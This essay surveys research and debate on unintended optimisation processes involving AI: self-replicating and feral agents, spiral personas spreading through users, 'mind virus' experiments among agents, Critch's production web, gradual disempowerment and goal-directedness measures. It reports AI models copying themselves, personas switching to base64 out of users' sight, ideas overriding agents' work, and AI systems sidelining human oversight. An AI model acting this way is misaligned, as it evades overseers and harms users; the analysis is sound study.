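Ramsey and Tao question the emphasis on selfishness. They argue that selfishness is not what makes evolving AI dangerous.

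Evolving AI could do harm without any drive to dominate, just by using a lot of resources. Biology offers some support for this. Cyanobacteria had no such drive, but around 2.4 billion years ago they began to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, a by-product of photosynthesis that was poisonous to many other microbes. *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, TechRadar's article about the work of Müller and colleagues, reports their concern that efficient self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

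If so, breeding AI to be docile provides only partial protection. A docile system would not resist being turned off, but people would first have to notice the harm and find all the copies.

### What self-copying does not prove

In tests, AI models have copied themselves, sometimes without explicit instructions. Müller and colleagues say this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution but could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

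The missing step is easier to see in a machine that the mathematician John von Neumann imagined in the 1940s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains that the machine has a blueprint and three parts that together reproduce the whole, plus a fourth part that does something unrelated to copying. If a random change to the blueprint damages one of the first three parts, the machine's offspring can't reproduce, but if the change alters only the fourth part, all later generations can inherit it.

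An AI model that copies its files exactly produces no differences for selection to act on, though a million identical copies may still be a serious problem. Notes or further training could make the copies differ, but selection would also require that the copies pass those differences on and that the differences affect which lineages survive outside human control. A test in which a model copies itself does not establish that any of these conditions hold.

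AI systems might struggle to survive outside human control, since large models need expensive hardware that somebody is usually watching. Domestication can likewise make a species worse at surviving in nature, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants. Many domestic species have gone feral anyway.

A feral population of AI agents could reasonably be called a new optimisation process. Nobody would be trying to keep it alive, and it would stop if humans had to do the copying. By contrast, breeding AI is an old kind of process that farmers also use, although developers can do it much faster.

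### What would settle the dispute

Both sides think that blind evolution of AI agents in the open would be dangerous, and both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry even finds it plausible that some will eventually get loose, either by accident or because somebody releases them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", which would be hard to reconcile with open models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether a system could evolve at all.

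The two sides disagree about how close the danger is and how much evidence governments should need before they act. Müller and colleagues say that when experts consider the collapse of society possible, people should prepare for the worst case. Boudry replies that precaution can also kill people, and blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

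Tracing the ancestry of escaped AI agents could show more clearly whether Boudry or Müller and colleagues are right. If agents had copied themselves without permission for several generations, and later generations were harder to remove because of inherited changes that nobody had designed, Boudry could no longer say that AI remains domesticated. If self-copying became common but escaped agents kept dying out, or survived only when people rewrote them, the warning from Müller and colleagues would look premature.

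Hendrycks's argument has to be tested differently, because it also covers AI systems that people choose. The argument would be stronger if resistance to oversight became more common in successive products even though buyers and developers were trying to select against it. Boudry cites evidence of the opposite trend, with newer models doing better on alignment tests. But developers use such tests to decide what to change, so the scores could improve even if behaviour that the tests miss did not.

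## Text and personas that spread through people and models

Text can spread through AI systems even if nobody copies a model. Someone might ask a chatbot for a poem about its inner life, like the result and post it on a forum. A reader might then paste the poem into another chatbot, get a similar poem back and post that too. A replicator is something that leaves copies of its structure at a rate that depends on its own properties, so these poems are replicators if their content affects how many copies they leave.

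### The copying cycle

In each round, a model writes a text, a person posts it, and some of the people who see it give it to a model, which writes the next text. AI agents that read and post on their own can take these people's place. Text can also spread more slowly through training. Developers collect training text from the web, so a new model may learn themes that older models' users posted a year earlier. Unlike the traits passed on in subliminal learning, these themes are visible to anyone who reads the training data.

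Variation arises when a model rewords the text, or when people edit it or combine it with another text. Selection happens at almost every step. People post only some of what models write, moderators delete some posts, readers try only a few, and a prompt that works on one model may do nothing on another.

Suppose 1,000 people see a prompt meant to give a chatbot a certain character. One per cent try it, it works for half of them, and 20 per cent of that half post their own version to an equally large audience. Each post then leads to 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 new post, so the number of new posts per round stays constant. If a variant gets 30 per cent to post instead of 20, each post leads to 1.5 new ones, and a single post grows to about 58 new posts in the tenth round. But this growth continues only if new versions inherit whatever made people post. If the chatbot would have produced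 the same character from any vaguely similar prompt, selection between prompts has little effect.

### Spiral personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes the best-known possible case. While looking into reports of psychosis among chatbot users, Lopez found many people who posted on behalf of a persona, a character their chatbot had taken on. The personas typically claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about consciousness, recursion and above all spirals, so she called them spiral personas.

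Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, a few cases over the next few months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. Because that model had been available since May 2024, she suspects that an update on 27 March 2025 started the rise. The late April update that made the model overly flattering came too late to have started it.

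In the typical case, a user reported in April that their AI had "awakened". In May the user introduced the persona on Reddit, and in June the two of them began a project, such as a website or a campaign for AI rights. By July the persona was writing nearly all the user's comments, and some users pasted messages to each other so that two personas could talk. One pair of personas switched to base64, an encoding their users probably couldn't read. Lopez admits she ordered the stages this way partly for the sake of the story, and that their timing varied.

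Two kinds of text matter most for copying personas. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to call up a spiral persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. "Spores" are longer records of one particular persona, which let its user bring it back in a new conversation or on a different model. Users often moved personas to other companies' models this way, in many cases at the persona's suggestion. Many of the manifestos users posted were openly meant to get into future models' training data.

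Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user. She thinks most cases qualify, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs, but she also describes many as benign and says psychosis was the exception. The effects she reports range from preventing a suicide to causing one. Her best guess is that the behaviour mostly emerged without a plan, through personas that were not malicious, though she doesn't rule out something more deliberate.

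### What the sample can support

Lopez doesn't say how many cases she confirmed. She found people through their public posts, so her sample leaves out personas whose users never posted and may overstate how well spiral personas spread. She lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether these were more common among her cases than among other people who post about AI consciousness.

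Her follow-up article, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), reports that about 30 per cent of cases led to a project, well below the "very consistent development" of the first post. It also reports that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals since 7 August 2025, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. She doesn't say what either figure is a percentage of. OpenAI brought the model back within days, after users campaigned for it. The timing suggests that the personas depended on GPT-4o, but some users may have lost interest anyway, and she gives no figure for how many accounts would normally have gone quiet.

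The sample is good evidence that the pattern existed and that people copied seeds and spores on purpose. It can't show how common the pattern was, how much harm it did, or whether some variants displaced others.

### The pattern behind the persona

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas asks what would follow if these personas really were parasites. He argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, which can exist in a model, a person's mind or a forum post, and that the persona is more like a symptom. Just as a cold spreads by making people sneeze, the pattern spreads by producing a character that people want to keep, help and show to others.

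A persona's friendliness is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is harmless. Suppose one seed produces a persona that demands to be posted everywhere, and another produces a gentle one that is sad about being forgotten when the chat ends. Users may ignore the first and work hard to help the second, so the second seed could spread faster even if nobody is lying. Douglas adds that selection could favour personas that appear to suffer, or even ones that do suffer. He does not think this justifies dismissing what personas say about themselves, but it does make their sincerity a poor test of safety.

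In biology, how much a parasite can harm its host without limiting its own spread depends on how it passes between hosts. Douglas applies this idea to four routes of transmission.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm that selection would allow |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Months of engagement | Low, possibly even mutual benefit |
| Posts on forums | Enough health to keep posting | Higher |
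| Text that enters training data | A single upload | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No limit set by harm to people |

For example, a persona whose user posts one seed a month for a year spreads 12 seeds. A persona that gets its user to post five a day for a month spreads 150, even if the user then breaks down and stops posting.

### Four predictions

Douglas draws four predictions from this:

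- Within about a year, variants should specialise, for instance in long relationships or in rapid posting on a particular platform.
- Features that help the pattern to spread, such as a wish for continuity and calls for AI rights, should persist, while decorative ones such as spirals and alchemical symbols should drift.
- If AI companies suppress the personas, versions that evade the measures should appear within months.
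- Cases should split into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between. He is least sure of this one.

He also says two findings would count against the idea. If the personas still look alike in late 2026, selection is probably weak. If individual personas spread by several routes at once, parasitology is not much help.

It is now late 2026, but nobody seems to have published the counts of variants that would test the first prediction. The little available evidence doesn't favour it. Lopez's original cases often combined seeds, websites and manifestos, and the main change she has reported since is a decline. If only a few people are still involved, there may have been too few rounds of copying for variants to specialise, as Douglas himself warned. In that case, a lack of specialisation wouldn't count against the prediction, but it would also mean that selection had had little effect.

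He lists several ways the comparison may fail. People and models can freely combine texts, so there may be no stable lineages. A model can also reason about what would spread, and a developer can withdraw the model that a pattern depends on, as OpenAI briefly did.

### Texts passed along chains of models

Controlled experiments can separate the changes models make to a text from what people do with it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a human-written text to a language model, passed its output to a fresh copy of the model, and continued for 50 steps. In each chain, the model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Six models, three tasks, 20 starting texts and five repeats produced 1,800 chains.

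At each step the researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the final text into a new chain moves the value toward *I* / (1 − *s*). The researchers call this point an attractor and define its strength as 1 − *s*. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4. A text that starts at −1 ends successive chains at −0.1, 0.26 and 0.40, while one that starts at 1 ends them at 0.7, 0.58 and 0.53. Both approach 0.5, and the attractor's strength is 0.6.

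Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was stronger when the task gave models more freedom, so it was strongest when they continued a text and weakest when they only rephrased it. It was also stronger for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost zero, than for the other properties. Differences between models after the first step could later reverse. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

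An attractor can be strong in this sense even if the final texts vary widely, because *s* is 0 and the strength is 1 whenever the final value has nothing to do with the initial one. With the two Llama models, positivity ended up clustered around two different values, which a single line can't represent.

These chains also contain no selection, because every text leaves exactly one successor. In terms of the Price equation, all the change comes from the mutation term. Models that keep rewriting text in the same direction can therefore move it towards a target that nobody chose. However, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that stories in an earlier chain of 50 agents stayed the same for several steps and then changed in bursts, so the change isn't always gradual.

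### Ideas bred to spread among agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads by getting the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They added selection by having a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite candidate texts over several generations and keeping the ones that spread best among other agents.

In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One agent had an idea written into its system prompt and could only send messages. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate people took hold in groups of Gemini 3 Flash agents, where some agents stopped working on the project to promote it. It did not take hold in groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

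A second experiment tested whether an idea could spread further. Agents met in pairs for ten turns each, and afterwards lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. One of these files became part of the agent's system prompt the next time it ran. When a text told agents to carry out a specific action, agents that had saved it in this file passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent for those that had saved it elsewhere. At these rates, an agent that saved the text in the system prompt file has to meet only two new agents for the text to keep spreading, while one that saved it elsewhere has to meet six.

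Ideologies often changed as they spread. A text promoting American dominance turned into a reminder that the agents depended on their Linux servers, and a text about AI rights dropped the rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that treat one another as real. These diluted versions spread as well as the originals, which supports Douglas's point that what persists need not be the original message. When texts were selected for keeping their message intact, the resulting texts included instructions for agents to copy them word for word.

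Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions stopped almost all spread, and the researchers failed to breed a text that overcame it. Some warned agents persuaded the carrier to delete the text. The texts also spread poorly when agents had tasks to do, mostly because the agents got distracted and forgot to pass them on.

The successful texts shared many features with spiral personas, including talk of resonance, consciousness and persistence. But most of these themes were about as common in texts that Kimi K2.5 had just written as in those that had survived selection, so they come largely from the models' own associations. Talk of a coming great unity appeared in 50 per cent of the new texts and only 14 per cent of the survivors. Removing the themes made harmful texts spread less well on average, so the themes do seem to help somewhat.

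If models readily produce these themes whenever the subject is persistence or spreading, two similar personas among Lopez's cases need not have a common ancestor. Lopez noticed that some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which she took as a sign that the themes had arisen independently. She also got GPT-4o to talk about the Spiral without a seed. Douglas suggests in a footnote that prions may be a better comparison than viruses. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold, but those proteins already had the potential to do so, and little information passes between them. If seeds work like that, they can spread without evolving much.

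### Moltbook

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for them. It followed 27,269 agents over nine days and found that religions and group identities appeared within three to five days. But only 4.1 per cent of the interaction was reciprocal, and 88.8 per cent of comments were shallow.

Other studies seem to disagree about whether moods spread there. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analysed almost 2.9 million posts and found that negative posts drew many more replies, but those replies were mostly neutral and negativity hardly spread from one day to the next. Both findings can be true if quarrels start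 within a thread and then die out. *MoltNet* also found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from their stated personas, which looks more like a response to reward than copying.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread self-copying ideas on Moltbook, but no clear success. Their own method also failed on a local imitation of the site, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. The method worked moderately well on Gemini 3 Flash, but only when an installation script overwrote the agent's instructions, much as an ordinary computer virus would. It is also hard to know how much of the activity on Moltbook came from agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

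### Why people share the texts

One of the first replies to Lopez's post objected that it left out people's reasons for spreading the texts. Someone who believes that a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot has an obvious reason to post its appeals. According to the reply, calling that person a host is like describing Christianity as a text that makes people build churches, without mentioning that Christians believe it. The reply also argued that this kind of account can't be used to predict which texts will spread, because that depends on what people find convincing.

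Another reader answered that the copying works the same way whether or not the claims are true. Lopez replied that consent is irrelevant, since a parasite could make an infected ant feel happy. She also thinks many users act both out of altruism and because the persona inflates their sense of their own importance.

The texts can still be replicators even if this objection is right, since a text that spreads because it appeals to people's kindness is still spreading because of its properties. But the objection helps explain why the parasite comparison has led to so few predictions so far. Epidemiologists can forecast an outbreak once they have measured how often one case leads to another, even if they don't understand why. Nobody has measured this for seeds, so forecasts have to rest on psychology, including people's reasons for spreading them.

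### Chain letters with a voice

For generations, chain letters have told readers to copy them, and cults have recruited members who recruit others. Many of the seeds and manifestos would still spread if people wrote them by hand, but more slowly. Some people did pursue the target, since the users who posted seeds wanted more personas to awaken. OpenAI and most of its users had no such aim, but people can use a tool to pursue a goal that its maker and other users don't share.

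Spiral personas seem to spread by an old process, much as chain letters do, but with a new and unusually persuasive participant. Unlike a chain letter, a chatbot can answer its reader's doubts, talk to the reader every evening for three months, and write the next letter. These contributions depend on the AI, and a company can interrupt them by changing one model, whereas no one has that kind of control over a chain letter.

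Spread among agents could be newer, because no person has to find the text convincing or decide to pass it on. In the experiments, the researchers chose the target themselves, since they wanted the texts to spread and selected them for it. Releasing such a text to install malicious software would be misuse. The diluted ideologies come closer to a new process, because the agents kept spreading messages after the content had drifted from what anyone intended. For now, a paragraph of warning is enough to stop them if whoever runs the agents includes it.

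## Automated firms and institutions as a disputed case

Some processes carry on when a participant drops out, because another takes over its role. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch named these robust agent-agnostic processes, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. They differ from the spread of an idea among agents, which a warning can stop because each agent that refuses to pass the idea on breaks a link in the chain. Critch fears that competition between automated firms could become a robust agent-agnostic process and end in human extinction, even if no person or AI system wanted that. Some critics say this could happen only if the AI systems were badly made, and others say he is describing an ordinary market at a higher speed. No economy has yet run on automated firms, so all sides rely mostly on stories, arguments and analogies.

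### Processes that outlast their members

Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but different people may be at the front by the end. Such a process fits Flint's definition of an optimising system, and its members can also swap roles without changing where the group ends up.

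Critch thinks it may sometimes be easier to influence a whole group of AI companies than to influence one of them. If a government shuts down one company's dangerous system, competitors may fill the gap, so changing the conditions under which they all compete could work better.

Critch also looks for a control loop that keeps the process on course. In an economy, the loop is competition, since faster producers win customers and slower ones go out of business. Such processes can also be good. He supports a proposal for regulators of AI to compete in something like a market, because that competition could protect people.

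### The production web

Critch's main story starts with software that advises managers. The table follows it to the point where nobody can stop the firms.

| What happens | Check that people lose |
|---|---|
| The software becomes good enough to run whole teams, and firms that don't use it fall behind. | Managers no longer make the decisions. |
| Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. | Outside companies can no longer stop the firms by refusing to deal with them. |
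| The software learns to write software, including upgrades to itself. Software and robots replace the remaining staff, who leave with generous payments. | No employee is left to object, strike or report a problem. |
| Banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies. | Regulators lose the records that showed what the firms were doing. |
| The firms sell people a wealth of very cheap goods. | Courts can't find the harm to consumers that competition law requires. |
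| People come to depend on the firms, whose sites are well defended. | Governments can no longer shut the firms down. |

By the end, even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or only keep them content. Once the firms no longer need to keep anyone content, they do less and less for people. Eventually they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

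In a second version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Critch's point is that all three versions end the same way, but he wrote the endings himself, so they illustrate his claim but are not evidence for it.

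Keeping people involved may not help either. In another of Critch's stories, two countries promise all-out retaliation and use AI to watch for attacks. A false alarm starts the same war whether a computer launches the missiles or an official launches them under orders.

One reader objected that Critch assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against a company that replaces its staff. Unless this resistance lasts, the objection casts more doubt on when the changes in Critch's story would happen than on whether they would.

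### Why would the firms turn on their owners?

Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, asked in a comment on the post how the firms come to act against their own shareholders. Competition can force a firm to produce and invest as much as possible, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. An AI manager that served its shareholders would automate and trade as in the story, then hand over the profits when they asked. It would also warn the board if the firm was heading for disaster. If it does neither, Christiano says, it is misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the remedy is to build AI systems that do what their owners want.

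Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagines a board that meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct small errors. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board cuts them, even though the AI might warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree.

Without the meetings, even rare errors would accumulate. If one decision in 10,000 went seriously against the owners' interests, a million unreviewed decisions would include about 100 such errors, though the firm might be able to reverse most of them.

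Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its board happy from day to day, while drifting away from what the board wants, is a central example of misalignment. The two were now partly arguing about what counts as misalignment. They were describing the same failing firm, but Critch would fix it with agreements between firms and Christiano with better AI. Another commenter suggested that it would be more useful to ask how much work the reviews take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, competition is mostly to blame when firms drop them. If a review takes as much effort as a large part of the original training, the alignment methods are inadequate.

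They also disagreed about the strength of competition. Critch worries that firms with no plan except to acquire more resources will outgrow firms that also care about people. Christiano thinks this would happen extremely slowly. Suppose one owner reinvests 95 per cent of their income while the average owner reinvests 99 per cent. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the fraction of the owner's original share that remains is

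10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

Christiano, who used these numbers, estimated about a half. Either way, the owner is far richer than before despite spending five times the average proportion of income on other things. But being richer wouldn't help an owner whose competitors got far enough ahead to take everything by force. Christiano names war and insecure property as the more serious dangers.

Another participant argued that a few powerful governments could stop the process, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch saw a 10 per cent or greater chance this century that countries or cultures would lose control over AI through competition until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single AI system. These were personal estimates from 2021, and he had already lowered both.

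Christiano seems right that the story is missing the decision by which a faithful manager stops serving its shareholders. But most people own few shares or none, and a manager can be perfectly faithful to its shareholders while harming everyone else.

### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people. A firm that treats its staff badly may lose them, and a government that ignores its citizens may lose their taxes and cooperation. If AI can do the work, institutions lose this reason to treat people well, even if nobody in charge becomes more selfish.

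*Position*, the conference version of the paper, gives the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. Such a state would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. It could also use AI to influence culture, which might make it harder for citizens to organise against it. Losses in one area therefore make losses in others more likely. For example, people who earn nothing have less political influence, and this loss of influence makes it harder for them to protect their income.

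The need for human labour has also limited which ideas can survive. A movement that ruined or killed its own members used to lose the people who could spread it. If AI systems produce its books, films and arguments, such a movement could keep growing.

The paper says that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

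### A factory and its waste water

An invented factory shows how this could work without any change in the factory's aim. Cleaning its waste water costs £3 million a year. If it stops cleaning, the town's drinking water gets worse, and illness and resignations cost the factory £20,000 a year for each worker it employs. With *n* workers, its yearly gain from not cleaning is

£3,000,000 − £20,000 × *n*

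With 400 workers, the factory would lose £5 million by not cleaning its water, so it cleans it. It then automates a few jobs at a time. At 200 workers it would still lose £1 million by not cleaning, so it keeps cleaning and the town notices no difference. Below 150 workers, polluting the river becomes profitable. The factory gains £1 million a year from polluting at 100 workers, and £3 million with no workers. If an inspector forces it to clean the water for a year and then leaves, it will start polluting again.

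Whether a faithful AI manager prevents this depends on who owns the factory. If 100 people in the town own it, and each would give up £40,000 a year for clean water, the water is worth £4 million a year to them, so the manager keeps cleaning it and Christiano's answer works. If the owners live elsewhere and care only about profit, an equally faithful manager stops cleaning it.

Competition can push even the local owners to pollute. Suppose the factory makes £2 million a year after paying for cleaning. A competitor stops cleaning its own water and lowers its prices, which costs the factory £2.5 million a year in revenue. The factory now loses £500,000 a year if it cleans and makes £2.5 million if it doesn't, so its owners have to stop cleaning, subsidise the factory or close it. A law that applied to both factories would solve the problem, as long as the state still had a reason to enforce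 it.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. If nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could copy the systems so cheaply that wages might fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. So the owners of capital would keep their influence even if most people lost theirs.

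Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were truthful. They would know what was coming and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI could be good if AI made better decisions than people do.

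Kulveit replied that owning something means little unless a state enforces the owner's rights. Davidson answered that this is already true. But a worker who loses their savings can earn more, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments can't, so people would depend on the state more than they do now.

Kulveit also doubts that the people formally in charge of large institutions control them. For example, Britain collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another reader pointed out that English kings did not lose their power peacefully, since Charles I was executed in the process. The example therefore shows that someone can keep formal power without having real power, but it is a poor precedent for this happening peacefully.

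Davidson and Kulveit disagree about culture in a similar way. Davidson expects people to keep control of culture by choosing what to pay for, while Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want.

Davidson tried to construct a stronger version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. It assumes about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned, and firms gain an advantage by using them anyway. People then adopt beliefs that justify what they already do, such as the belief that AI systems deserve resources for their own projects. People who disagree use less AI and lose influence. This could happen without AI rebelling, but only if the misalignment lasts. Davidson suspects that millions of AI systems working on the misalignment would either solve it or turn out to be much more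 dangerous.

### Resistance and other routes

Several works from 2026 dispute what the process needs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that it doesn't need competition. A single AI system that aims at human welfare could treat people's power to overrule it as an obstacle to that aim, and find it rational to manage those people until their authority was only formal. If so, a treaty that ended competition between AI companies would not be enough to prevent the process. But Christiano could reasonably call such a system misaligned, because most people want a say in their future as well as a comfortable life.

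*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how humans could gradually lose power through government. Public outrage about selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, which makes the delegation hard to reverse. This is a theoretical argument about the middle of the century, and each step needs its own evidence.

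Firms may also change well before they are fully automated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from what people want even if every team still includes a person.

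Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the strongest objection from social science. He says that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so the people in it watch their own decline without opposing it effectively. Yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the people AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths because their institutions differ.

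This makes a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness less plausible. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička himself says the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early, before most people had seen much harm.

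### An old pressure with a new result

Firms have always pursued profit, and many have polluted rivers and evaded laws without AI. Some participants in these debates conclude that the optimisation process already exists, that human slowness and regulation hold it back, and that AI mainly makes it faster. This view fits the early stages of the production web well. If humans did the AI's work there, firms would still compete and cut corners, only more slowly, which makes these stages a coordination failure.

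The novelty questions have different answers for the later stages. No firm is trying to create an economy that has no use for people. If humans did the work, such an economy could not last, because firms would still compete but would need living, reasonably healthy workers.

Removing a constraint can therefore change a process's target while leaving its rule the same. The factory maximises profit throughout, but after a disturbance it returns to clean water when it has 400 workers and to dirty water when it has 100. This counts as a new process if processes are identified by their targets rather than their rules. Either way, the factory's good record with 400 workers is weak evidence of what it will do with 100.

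Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Political scientists have long debated whether governments with large oil incomes answer less to their citizens because they need less tax from them. These governments still need soldiers, officials and oil workers, but automation could remove much of that need too.

### What data would count for each view

If Critch is right, competition matters even when the AI works as intended. Researchers could test this by comparing industries that use the same AI systems but face different levels of competition. The results would support him if firms facing more competition dropped human reviews sooner, even though boards in every industry said they wanted the reviews, and dropped them again after a regulator temporarily restored them.

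Christiano's view would gain support if investigations of firms that had harmed their owners usually found that an AI system had not done what the owners asked. In that case, better-aligned systems should solve the problem even in highly competitive markets. If automated firms caused the same kinds of harm as other firms in the same markets, only sooner and more often, AI would seem mainly to speed up harm that already occurs.

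If Kulveit and colleagues are right, public services and political rights should weaken in states that have come to depend on taxing AI profits, compared with states that depend on taxing wages, even where the AI is reliable. To separate this view from Davidson's, researchers would also need to know whether an automated institution changes course when the people formally in charge order it to. If it does, power has become concentrated, but if it regularly carries on as before, those people have lost power too.

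The production web should be visible in sales records, as automated firms sell more to one another and less to anyone else. These sales would be a warning only if less and less of the firms' final output reached people, since steelmakers, for example, already sell almost entirely to other firms.

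## How such processes can be detected and measured

Sales records might reveal an economy that has stopped serving people, but most unintended processes would be harder to detect. If an assistant's answers slowly change, the cause could be an optimisation process, a change in who uses the assistant, or chance. Researchers have developed several tests to help distinguish these causes, but have tried most of them only on small artificial problems.

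### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to describe a system as having goals when this helps to predict what it will do. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but Newton's laws predict its path better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation that compares two descriptions of a system. A "device" follows rules that link its immediate surroundings to its next move. An "agent" chooses moves that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. (This sense of "agent" is broader than an AI agent and could include a mouse.) If both descriptions are equally likely to begin with, then

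P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The calculation needs a record of what the system observed and did. Orseau and colleagues tried it on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times more likely than the agent description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times more likely. A route to the blue balloon that took 66 steps instead of 36 still counted as an agent's, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

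Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device depends on which goals the investigator considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description was much more probable if the calculation allowed for a change of goal, but otherwise the device description was more probable. Random moves were given a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, although neither description predicted them well, so a high probability for one description may only mean that the other was worse.

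*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Few systems pursue a goal perfectly, so the method makes a separate prediction for each level of success. Each prediction is the most random (maximum-entropy) behaviour that achieves that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. The score, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the best of these predictions does than a guess that treats every action as equally likely.

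Suppose an agent chooses between two actions many times and takes the better one 90 per cent of the time. A uniform guess gives each action a probability of 0.5. The best prediction based on the goal gives the better action a probability of 0.9. Its average advantage is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per choice

An agent that takes the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time scores 0.53 bits per choice. Over 100 choices, this adds up to about 53 bits of evidence that the agent isn't choosing at random. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits per choice, one that is always right scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. An agent that takes the worse action 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53, because doing that badly by chance is just as unlikely.

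MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated windy grid, where the goal was to reach one corner without going over a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

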